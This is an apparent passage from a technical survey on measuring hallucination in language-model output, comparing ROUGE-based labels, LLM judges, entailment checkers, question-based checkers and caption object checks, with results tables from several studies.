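The formula fails if the label errors are related to the detector's score. Santilli and colleagues show that a detector gets too high an AUROC if it tends to give high suspicion scores to sound answers that were mislabeled as hallucinated. Answer length can cause this, because ROUGE-L F1 falls as an answer gets longer and many detectors' scores also depend on length. For example, one simple detector multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each word of its answer, and treats a smaller product as more suspicious.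 Every probability is below 1, so longer answers tend to have smaller products. Long answers then tend to get both a high suspicion score and a hallucinated label, whether or not they are wrong.

Janiak and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral's zero-shot answers to NQ-Open questions. Perplexity uses the model's word probabilities, eRank and Eigenscore use its internal activations, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers.

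| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beats every detector and semantic entropy comes last of the five, but semantic entropy comes first with the judge's labels. A researcher who relied on ROUGE would therefore have picked the wrong detector and overestimated how good it was.

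Janiak and colleagues highlight a fall of "up to 45.9%" in perplexity's AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure, as is usual for a fall, gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrank by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

This was the largest fall among 36 comparisons across six detectors, two models and three datasets. The AUROC was lower with the judge's labels than with the ROUGE labels in 28 comparisons and higher in 8. For Llama, perplexity's average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. The ROUGE labels therefore seriously inflated some published-style results, but not all.

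To show that length could matter even when content stayed the same, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. "It is Paris" scores 0.50 against "Paris", but "It is Paris. It is Paris." scores 0.29 and fails the cutoff, although it contains no new information. As they added repetitions, the AUROC measured with ROUGE rose:

| Dataset | Original answers | One repetition | Two | Four |
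|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Janiak and colleagues don't name the detector they used for this test, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. But the procedure clearly made hallucination detection look more successful without making any answer more or less true.

Wrong answers do tend to be longer, so length is not purely a source of bias. In the table of detectors above, length alone still had an AUROC of 0.634 with the judge's labels. In another test, Mistral's accuracy was 69.7% when the prompt asked for brief answers, 63.4% with no instruction about length and 60.4% when it asked for detailed ones. Janiak and colleagues call length a contributing cause of hallucination, but argue in an appendix that it is not a direct cause, since step-by-step reasoning makes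 answers longer and often more accurate. Tests of detectors should therefore report length alone as a baseline.

Santilli and colleagues found the same bias across more conditions, with four models, four datasets, eight detectors and seven ways of labeling answers. Baselines that used only length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when they came from LLM judges. The two judges also agreed best with people, who decided whether each of 450 answers from a Qwen model was equivalent to the reference, ignoring harmless extra detail.

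The next metric was ROUGE-L recall, which does not fall when an answer contains extra words. With a cutoff of 1, it accepts "The capital of France is Paris" and rejects "4 July 1778", correcting both errors from the opening examples. But it also accepts "Paris, Lyon or Marseille", so a model could pass by listing several answers.

### Two meanings of a hallucinated answer

Even a labeler that ignored length would need a rule for details that are not in the reference. Valjakka and colleagues define two rules. Each treats an answer as a set of claims and compares it with the reference answers R:

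- Reference faithfulness: an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that R does not support.
- Factual correctness: an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or at least one specific, checkable claim that is false.

The table applies both rules to examples based on theirs and adds the label ROUGE-L gives at a threshold of 0.3. The reference is "Paris" in every row except the fourth, where the question asks for the color of a clear sky and the reference is "Blue".

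| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness | ROUGE-L at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris. | Sound | Sound | Sound (1.00) |
| Lyon. | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated (0) |
| Paris, founded in 1887. | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Sound (0.40) |
| Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean. | Hallucinated | Sound | Hallucinated (0.25) |
| I am not sure. | Sound | Sound | Hallucinated (0) |

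The two rules differ only in the fourth row, where the answer adds a true detail. ROUGE matches neither rule consistently. It accepts the false founding date because the answer is short, and it rejects the admission of uncertainty in the last row, which makes no factual claim. Studies differ on how to label that refusal, and Janiak and colleagues would count it as a hallucination.

Valjakka and colleagues applied the factual-correctness rule to 900 answers. They had Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). One person labeled all 900 answers, checking outside sources when the reference was not enough to judge a claim. A second person independently labeled 300 of them, and agreement between the two had a kappa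 of 0.81.

### Why ROUGE errs in opposite directions

Valjakka and colleagues looked for the cutoff that agreed best with the human labels instead of using a standard one. They used cross-validation, choosing the cutoff on two-thirds of each model's answers, applying it to the remaining third, and repeating this until every answer had a label. The average cutoffs were only 0.03 to 0.07, and kappa was 0.35 for Llama's answers, 0.47 for Gemma's and 0.39 for Mistral's. Even with a tuned cutoff, ROUGE agreed with the human labels far less than the second annotator did.

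The errors were mostly the opposite of those in the other study:

| Study | ROUGE-L cutoff | Sound answers flagged | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | 0.3 | 100 of 130 | 3 of 70 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | 0.03 to 0.07 | 63 of 499 | 195 of 401 |

The difference in cutoffs explains most of this. Valjakka and colleagues did not ask for brief answers, so the models often gave long explanations. The 138 correct answers they examined more closely averaged 48 words. An answer of that length that contains a one-word reference has a ROUGE-L of 2 ÷ 49, or 0.04. A cutoff of 0.3 would reject it, and even a cutoff of 0.07 accepts correct answers to one-word references only up to 27 words, so the best cutoff had to be very low.

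But such a low cutoff accepts answers that have almost nothing to do with the reference. Suppose the reference is a ten-word sentence, as is common in TruthfulQA, and the answer has 48 words. If they share only one word, such as "the", the answer scores 2 ÷ (10 + 48), or 0.034, and passes a cutoff of 0.03. A higher cutoff would catch more of these wrong answers but reject more of the correct ones.

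The human labels also contributed to the misses. Under the factual-correctness rule, an answer with one false detail is labelled hallucinated, even if the main answer is right, and ROUGE cannot distinguish such a detail from a true one. Whether ROUGE tends toward false alarms or misses in question answering therefore depends on the cutoff, the length of the answers and what the human annotators count as an error.

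### Absence from the reference and contradiction

Replacing word matching with a better model of meaning does not help if the labeling rule is wrong. Valjakka and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter entailment model that labeled an answer as hallucinated unless the reference entailed it. Kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05, close to chance agreement. The model flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinated and missed only 6 hallucinated ones. The one-word reference "Paris" cannot entail that the city is the capital of France, or the other details a chatbot usually adds. Lowering the required entailment probability from 0.5 to 0.01 raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40.

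LLM judges can make the same mistake if their instructions call for it. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges two prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, and it prohibited outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt stated that absence from the reference is not contradiction and that correct additional details are not hallucinations. The table shows kappa with the human labels for four of the judges, under the first prompt and then the second.

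| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

On Llama's answers, GPT-5.4 had 110 false alarms and 1 miss under the first prompt, and 20 false alarms and 13 misses under the second. It scored low under the first prompt because it followed the instruction to flag unsupported claims, while the human annotators were looking for false ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored well under both prompts, apparently because it applied the first one less literally. The small Llama judge got worse under the second prompt on two of the three sets, so clear instructions were not enough for every model.

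The second prompt was also longer and included a series of yes-or-no questions for the judge to follow. To separate the effect of this structure from that of the rule, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of both prompts and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. Across the 900 answers, kappa was 0.41 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 with the structured one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the factual-correctness prompts. The higher kappa therefore came from the rule, which took up only one sentence of the short factual-correctness prompt and specified that true information missing from the reference is not a hallucination.

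A further test confirmed that harmless elaboration caused many of the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took the 138 sound answers, which both annotators had accepted, and used another model to delete everything except the core answer without changing the remaining words. This cut the average length from 48 words to 16. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the original answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones.

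The second prompt scores high partly because it closely follows the annotators' instructions. Annotators told to check faithfulness would have agreed more with the first prompt. Valjakka and colleagues do not claim that one rule is always better. In summarization, the comparison text is a full source document, and researchers often want to flag claims it doesn't support, but a short reference answer is not meant to contain everything a good answer might say.

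## Checking text against its source by entailment and by questions

Two families of checkers compare the candidate with its source instead of with a reference. Entailment checkers estimate whether the source implies what the candidate states. Question-based checkers generate questions from the candidate, answer them from the source and compare those answers with the candidate's. Researchers developed the methods below between 2019 and 2024, mostly for news summaries. All test faithfulness to the source, not factual correctness.

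### How an entailment check works

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives a probability for each of three classes. To check faithfulness, we use the source as the premise and the candidate as the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019".

| Hypothesis | Correct class |
|---|---|
| The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019. | Entailment |
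| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. | Contradiction |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine after a trial in Norway. | Neutral |

Most checkers use only the entailment probability and treat a low value as a sign of hallucination, whether the candidate contradicts the source or adds information the source doesn't contain.

This method doesn't require the two texts to share words, so a good model can accept "won approval" and reject "2021". Whether a model does so depends on its training. Researchers train NLI models on large sets of labeled sentence pairs, such as SNLI, which is based on image captions, and MultiNLI (MNLI).

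### Early results with entailment models

In an early study, *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers checked 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries from each of three systems. They found errors in 8% of the summaries from the system with the lowest ROUGE-1 score (39.5), but in 26% and 25% of those from two newer systems with higher scores (40.9 and 41.5). In one summary, Prince George was due to give birth, because the system had joined his name to a statement about the duchess.

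Falke and colleagues then tried to avoid such errors by having a system write several summaries of each article and picking the one with the highest entailment score. Write E(d, s) for the probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence s:

Score = average over summary sentences s of [ max over source sentences d of E(d, s) ]

The formula takes the maximum because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average because the source should support every sentence in the summary.

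One study tested five NLI models on 107 articles for which a summarization system had written both correct and incorrect summaries. The system's own first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. Choosing by entailment gave error rates from 51.4% with the worst model to 28.0% with BERT. A second test, on 100 new articles, used ESIM, which had lowered the error rate slightly in the first. This time the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced a wrong summary with a correct one 11 times and a correct one with a wrong one 14 times. The difference is too small to show that ESIM did harm, but it clearly did not help. BERT was not ready in time for the second test, so the negative result applies to a weaker model.

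A simpler test used 373 source sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. ESIM ranked the incorrect one higher in 32.4% of cases and BERT in 35.9%, while people chose it in 16.1%. In one example, a newspaper reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A summarization system wrote that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five NLI models gave this an entailment probability of at least 96%. Almost every word of it comes from the source. NLI models are known to use word overlap as a shortcut, as Falke and colleagues note, so they can have the same weakness as the overlap metrics they were meant to improve on.

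### Training on artificial errors

One possible remedy was to train on the kinds of error that summarizers make. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built a checker called FactCC in this way. Human labels were too expensive to collect in large numbers, so they generated training examples by rule:

1. Take a sentence from a news article. The article supports it, so it counts as correct.
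2. Paraphrase it by translating it into another language and back. It still counts as correct.
3. Swap a name, number or pronoun for another, or negate a verb. It now counts as incorrect.
4. Repeat or delete a few random words, to imitate clumsy machine output.

Kryściński and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model on about a million generated examples, half of them incorrect. The model takes a whole article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis.

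Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 sentences from real summarizers, which they had labeled themselves. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct sentences that the checker accepts and the share of incorrect ones that it flags. Guessing gives 50%. FactCC reached 74.2%, while the same kind of BERT model trained on MNLI reached 51.5%. The comparison may be unfair to MNLI because they had removed its neutral examples, so the model never learned that information missing from the source counts as unsupported.

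A second version of FactCC also highlights the suspect words and the relevant passage in the article. With the highlights, crowd workers took 21% less time per sentence, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

FactCC has trouble with errors that its rules cannot produce. Most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to write as rules. It also checks one summary sentence at a time, so it misses errors in which a pronoun refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence.

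### Comparing sentence with sentence

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued in *SummaC* that NLI models had failed because they were trained on single sentences but given whole documents. SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and computes the probability that each source sentence entails each summary sentence. The table shows these probabilities for one article and its summary, whose third sentence is unsupported.

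| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The NLI model missed the error when it was given both texts whole, putting the probability of entailment at 0.91. In the table, the third summary sentence stands out. The simpler version of SummaC, called zero-shot because it needs no further training, averages the bottom row to get a score of 0.67.

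This is the same formula that Falke and colleagues used two years earlier, so splitting the texts cannot be the whole reason for SummaC's success. Laban and colleagues' own tests suggest that the NLI model mattered at least as much. On a benchmark of six datasets of labeled summaries, the formula's average balanced accuracy was 56.9% with one of the older models from the 2019 study and 72.1% with a large BERT model trained on MNLI and a newer dataset called VitaminC. Splitting the texts raised the accuracy of a model trained on MNLI alone from 56.4% to 70.3%, but the model trained on both datasets scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

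The second version of SummaC uses all the values in a column instead of only the highest. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges and turns the counts into a score, using weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. This makes the score less sensitive to a single outlier, but makes a low score harder to trace back to the source.

The next table gives balanced accuracy on three of the six datasets and the average over all six. FEQA and QuestEval are question-based methods, explained below.

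| Method | FactCC's test set | Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries | FRANK | Average of six | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI model on whole texts | 61.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 61.3 | 6,200 |
| FactCC | 75.9 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 62.8 | 13,900 |
| FEQA | 53.6 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 58.7 | 34 |
| QuestEval | 66.6 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 23 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 83.8 | 58.4 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 435 |
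| SummaC, trained | 89.5 | 66.4 | 81.6 | 74.4 | 433 |

FactCC did well on its own test set but was close to guessing on the XSum summaries, so it had learned to detect only a narrow range of errors. The trained version of SummaC improved on the best earlier method by five points on average. Its accuracy on the XSum summaries, corrected for the unequal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries, was still only 66.4%.

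### One false sentence in a long summary

Averaging has the same drawback that overlap metrics have with long texts. If a summary has k sentences, one of which scores f while the others score t, the average is:

Average = t − (t − f) ÷ k

If each true sentence scores t = 0.95 and a false one scores f = 0.05, a three-sentence summary with one false sentence averages 0.65, while a ten-sentence summary with the same false sentence averages 0.86. A cutoff between those averages can therefore flag the shorter summary and miss the error in the longer one.

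Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the average would give 0.05 in both cases, and 0.04 instead of 0.67 in the SummaC example. But with the minimum, a single wrongly low score from the NLI model causes a false alarm. If the model wrongly gives low scores to 5% of supported sentences, and these errors are independent, the minimum will flag 14% of faithful three-sentence summaries and 40% of ten-sentence ones. A developer who wants to find false statements should therefore look at the individual sentence scores and treat the average as a measure of how much of the text the source supports.

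### Evidence spread over several sentences

Comparing single sentences fails when the evidence is split across two sentences. Suppose an article reads "Capybara Joejoe lives in Las Vegas. He has almost 60,000 followers on Instagram." The summary "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" is faithful, but neither source sentence entails it alone, because the second doesn't identify "he". Laban and colleagues recognized this problem, but using pairs of neighboring source sentences as premises raised the trained version's accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

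In *AlignScore* (2023), Zha, Yang and colleagues introduced a general-purpose checker of the same name that uses longer premises. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it works. Its developers trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on data from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, fact verification and paraphrase, after converting every example into a context, a claim and a label. To check a summary, AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against each chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages them. A chunk that size would normally contain both sentences about Joejoe, but not evidence from both the beginning and end of a long report. Averaging also still dilutes the effect of a single false sentence.

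Another approach selects the premise separately for each summary sentence. Infuse, the method in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024), ranks the source sentences by how strongly each one entails the summary sentence. It then adds them to the premise one at a time in that order, so sentences that are far apart in the source can jointly support the summary sentence. However, a source sentence that only explains who "he" is may entail almost nothing by itself and rank low.

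Researchers can also train the NLI model on longer texts. According to *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020), a model trained on MNLI ranked pairs of sentences reasonably well but not summaries of whole documents. Its results improved steadily as the training premises got longer, and it eventually outperformed FactCC.

### Learning from a larger model

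The rules for creating artificial errors also sometimes fail to produce one. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Falsesum, a later dataset of altered human summaries. In the source, a water-logged sinkhole nearly swallowed a fire truck. Falsesum replaced "sinkhole" with "water" in the summary and labeled the result inconsistent, although it is still more or less true.

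Gekhman and colleagues used real machine-written summaries instead. They trained T5 models of five sizes on XSum and had each summarize CNN/DailyMail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, then labeled every summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. It labeled 68% of the smallest model's summaries and 14% of the largest model's as inconsistent, so the 1.4 million examples covered both crude and subtle errors. Experts who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 89. In 10 of the 11 mistakes, FLAN-PaLM had labeled an inconsistent summary as consistent.

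They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on these examples and on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult entailment examples. The table compares the model with earlier methods on the five summary datasets in *TRUE*. Scores are AUROC multiplied by 100. Q² is a question-based method from 2021. The QAGS summaries come from the study by Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries | QAGS, XSum | FRANK | SummEval | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | Average |
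|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.3 | 56.3 | 84.0 | 70.1 | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| Q² | 68.7 | 70.9 | 87.8 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 77.9 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 71.3 | 78.1 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| T5 trained on ANLI | 77.9 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 89.4 | 82.7 |
| FLAN-PaLM (the teacher) | 76.0 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 83.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| T5 trained on ANLI and TrueTeacher | 78.1 | 89.4 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 89.4 | 87.8 |

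The smaller model outperformed its teacher, probably because it had only one task to learn and many examples of it. It scored an average of five points higher than T5 trained on ANLI alone, but the gain came from only three of the five datasets. On the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labeled, the extra training made almost no difference.

Gekhman and colleagues also compared several kinds of artificial data, using 100,000 examples of each and only articles from CNN/DailyMail. The next table shows the average AUROC on summaries of articles from CNN/DailyMail and from XSum.

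| Training data for T5 | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| ANLI and FactCC's examples | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| ANLI and Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| ANLI and TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

FactCC's examples and Falsesum improved results on familiar articles but worsened them on unfamiliar ones. TrueTeacher was the only method tested that improved both. But the systems that wrote its training summaries had learned their style from XSum, so XSum was not entirely new to it and was a weaker test than a fully independent dataset would have been.

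Gekhman and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find out why their TrueTeacher data worked better than Falsesum's. Falsesum's summaries and labels gave an average of 80.8 on *TRUE*, and relabeling the summaries with FLAN-PaLM raised this to 85.3. TrueTeacher's summaries gave 85.5 with labels made as unreliable as Falsesum's, and 86.4 with their own labels. Realistic errors and accurate labels therefore helped about equally.

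### Checking by questions

Question-based checkers break a summary into smaller parts than sentences. Wang and colleagues proposed a method called QAGS (question answering and generation for summarization). It has four steps:

1. Pick out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. Have a language model write questions to which these are the answers, and keep the 20 most probable questions.
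3. Have a second model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. Compare the two answers by the F1 of their words, and average over all the questions.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an article about a knife attack in London by Usman Khan. The summary calls the attacker Faisal Khan and places the attack in Cambridge. The table also lists the F1 score for each pair of answers, calculated without "a" and "the".

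| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |

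The average is 0.38, and a reader can see from the questions what is wrong. But the last step still relies on word overlap, this time between short answers. The wrong first name scores 0.50 because the surname matches. If one answer is "Donald Trump" and the other is "the President of the United States Donald Trump", the F1 is also 0.50, although both are correct. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the F1 is zero for two correct answers to where some mummified birds were found, "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary.

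Durmus, He and Diab (2020) independently developed a very similar method, FEQA. It hides a phrase in a summary sentence and generates a question with that phrase as the expected answer, so only the source has to be searched. The table gives the Pearson correlation with human judgments of faithfulness in both studies.

| Metric | QAGS study, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS study, XSum | FEQA study, CNN/DailyMail | FEQA study, XSum |
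|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Entailment (ESIM) | – | – | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| The study's own question-based method | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

FEQA's correlations are probably lower on CNN/DailyMail because Durmus and colleagues left out every sentence the system had copied from the source. Such sentences are nearly always faithful and easy for any metric to score correctly.

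Both studies present questions as better than entailment, but they compared their methods with weak entailment models. One of these, ESIM, had failed to improve summaries in 2019. On the 373 sentence pairs from that 2019 study, QAGS chose the incorrect sentence 27.9% of the time and FactCC 30.0%, a difference of about eight pairs. Entailment methods moved ahead once NLI models improved. In the SummaC comparison, FEQA averaged 58.7%, below even the plain MNLI model applied to whole texts. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) reports that ChatGPT beat all earlier methods at choosing the correct sentence, as well as the human result from Falke and colleagues.

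Later question-based methods mainly changed how they compare answers. QuestEval averages word overlap, BERTScore and an estimate of whether the source can answer the question. It also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary, which can reveal omissions. QAFactEval uses a model trained to compare answers and gives a score of zero if the source has no answer.

Generating and answering questions is slow. In the SummaC comparison, QuestEval processed 23 documents a minute and SummaC more than 430 on the same hardware. Using fewer questions saves time but reduces accuracy. When the number of questions was cut from 20 to 10, the correlation for QAGS on CNN/DailyMail fell from 0.55 to 0.41.

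### Why results differ so much between datasets

Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between a question-answering method and faithfulness, compared with 0.55 for QAGS. Most of this gap seems to come from the difference in summaries, since Maynez and colleagues used only XSum, where QAGS itself reached just 0.17. Even that score depended partly on the reference. XSum references contain details that the articles lack, so Wang and colleagues put the reference sentence back at the top of each article before running QAGS.

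XSum is difficult for these methods because its summaries heavily reword the article. Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions and answers about XSum summaries. The answering model got 1.75% of the questions wrong when it used the summary and 32.5% wrong when it used the article. In another 8%, both answers were correct but shared too few words to match. With this much noise, a low score often reflects a failure of the checker. Durmus and colleagues reached 0.26 on XSum, but only after removing sentences that annotators found meaningless, which would have produced meaningless questions.

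Using a better question-answering model did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tried three models whose F1 on a standard reading test ranged from 76 to 84. On CNN/DailyMail, the model with the highest F1 gave the lowest correlation, 0.51, and the one with the lowest F1 gave the highest, 0.55. Redesigning the whole question-based method helped more. In the TrueTeacher comparison, QuestEval and Q² had AUROCs of 65.3 and 68.7 on the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labeled, well above guessing. These newer methods had improved on XSum but still scored below the entailment model trained on ANLI, which reached 77.9.

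### Locating the error

A mismatched answer should also show which words are wrong, so developers had used question-based methods to correct summaries. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested this assumption in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*. They ran QuestEval and QAFactEval on three sets of summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words, and compared the results with those of a crude rule that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun that does not occur in the source. The rule located the errors better on all three sets, although the question-based methods were sometimes better at judging whole summaries.

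Question-based checkers can mark true words as false because a question about one part of a summary usually repeats other parts. In one example, a summary correctly reports that someone collects matchbox labels but invents the detail that this has gone on for 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the checker generates the question "What has this person been collecting for 15 years?" The 15 years are not in the source, so a good answering model finds no answer, and the checker marks "matchbox labels" as false. For the unfaithful XSum summaries in one dataset, 93% of QAFactEval's questions and 45% of QuestEval's contained an invented detail of this kind.

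Shorter questions avoid this but may be ambiguous. If a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, the question might be only "Where was there heavy rain?" The article also mentions rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so the model may return those counties instead, which would make a correct statement look wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues then had people write the questions instead of a question generator, producing 2,186 of different lengths. Short, medium and long questions all located errors about as badly as the automatic ones. Results improved only when the researchers used the human labels to choose the best question for each phrase, and a real checker would not have those labels. They concluded that the approach itself is flawed and recommended entailment instead. A question that repeats nearly the whole sentence is in effect an entailment check with an extra step that can fail.

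These faults matter less for judging a whole summary. A question can repeat an invented detail only if the summary contains one, so the low score is still right for the summary even when the metric assigns it to the wrong words.

### Languages other than English

Entailment checkers depend on labeled training data, most of which is in English. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, tested them in 19 languages. They had the multilingual model BLOOMZ-mt write short biographies of 500 people, then compared each biography with the person's Wikipedia article using ROUGE, name overlap, and SummaC's method with a multilingual NLI model.

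For samples in English and Chinese, native speakers also counted how many facts in each sentence Wikipedia supported. The entailment score correlated at 0.49 with the supported share, compared with 0.21 for ROUGE-1 precision. For sentences that contained only one fact, the entailment correlation fell to 0.35. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that NLI models are poor at checking isolated facts. But the two entailment correlations are not directly comparable because, judging by the reported scores for random guessing, only about one in ten of the ordinary sentences was fully supported, compared with about half of the single facts.

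The evidence for the lower-resource languages is weaker, because no one labeled the biographies. Instead, Kang and colleagues checked whether two automatic scores agreed, one comparing a biography with Wikipedia and the other comparing it with other biographies that the same model wrote of the same person. The correlation was 0.55 in English and 0.56 in Chinese, but only 0.09 in Finnish and 0.05 in Korean. We would expect this if the NLI model worked badly in Finnish and Korean. However, BLOOMZ-mt also wrote very little in those languages (two tokens on average in Korean), which could have lowered the correlation even if the NLI model worked well.

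More training data can help. Gekhman and colleagues generated TrueTeacher examples in English, French, Spanish and German and added them to the training data of a multilingual checker. Its AUROC improved in 35 of 45 languages and rose overall from 71.6 to 75.3. Adding only the English examples improved AUROC in 32 languages, so part of what the checker learned carried over to other languages. The test set had only about 70 examples per language, so the result for any single language is uncertain.

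### Unsupported or false

Entailment-based and question-based checks both count a true statement as an error if the source doesn't support it. Laban and colleagues designed SummaC this way because summarizers of the time were mostly wrong when they went beyond the source. But in the BART summaries that Cao and colleagues labeled, about half of the unsupported names, dates and numbers were correct. The problem gets worse as the comparison text gets shorter, as Valjakka and colleagues found with brief reference answers.

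In principle, the three NLI classes could separate the two cases, with contradiction indicating a false statement and neutral an unsupported one. In practice, current evidence for this is poor. Kang and colleagues defined a score for unverifiable content that is high when the NLI model finds neither entailment nor contradiction:

Unverifiable = 1 − max(highest entailment probability, highest contradiction probability)

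Its correlation with the share of facts that people could not verify was only 0.28 for sentences and 0.12 for single facts. Even with a perfect neutral label, checking whether the added statement is true requires evidence from elsewhere, because the source contains none for or against it.

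## Breaking text into claims and looking each one up

Claim-based methods look for evidence outside the source. They split a text into short statements, search Wikipedia or the web for each one, and report the share that the evidence supports. This score comes closer to measuring factual correctness, but a true claim can still be counted as unsupported if the search finds nothing about it.

### Objects in captions

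One ancestor of these methods checks image captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program picks out the objects that a caption names, using a list of synonyms that maps "player" to "person", for example. It then compares them with a list of the objects in the image:

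CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

In one example, a system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photo with no bench. One of the caption's three objects is hallucinated, so its CHAIRᵢ is 0.33. Another system wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which is correct. The false caption scored higher on the caption metrics CIDEr (0.87 against 0.54) and SPICE (0.22 against 0.13), while the correct one scored slightly higher on METEOR (0.26 against 0.23).

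Across the captions of three systems, the correlation between these metrics and the absence of hallucinated objects was only 0.17 to 0.32. Training a system to maximize CIDEr could make it hallucinate more. It raised TopDown's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues trained five systems with and without this objective. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose for three of them, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for the other.

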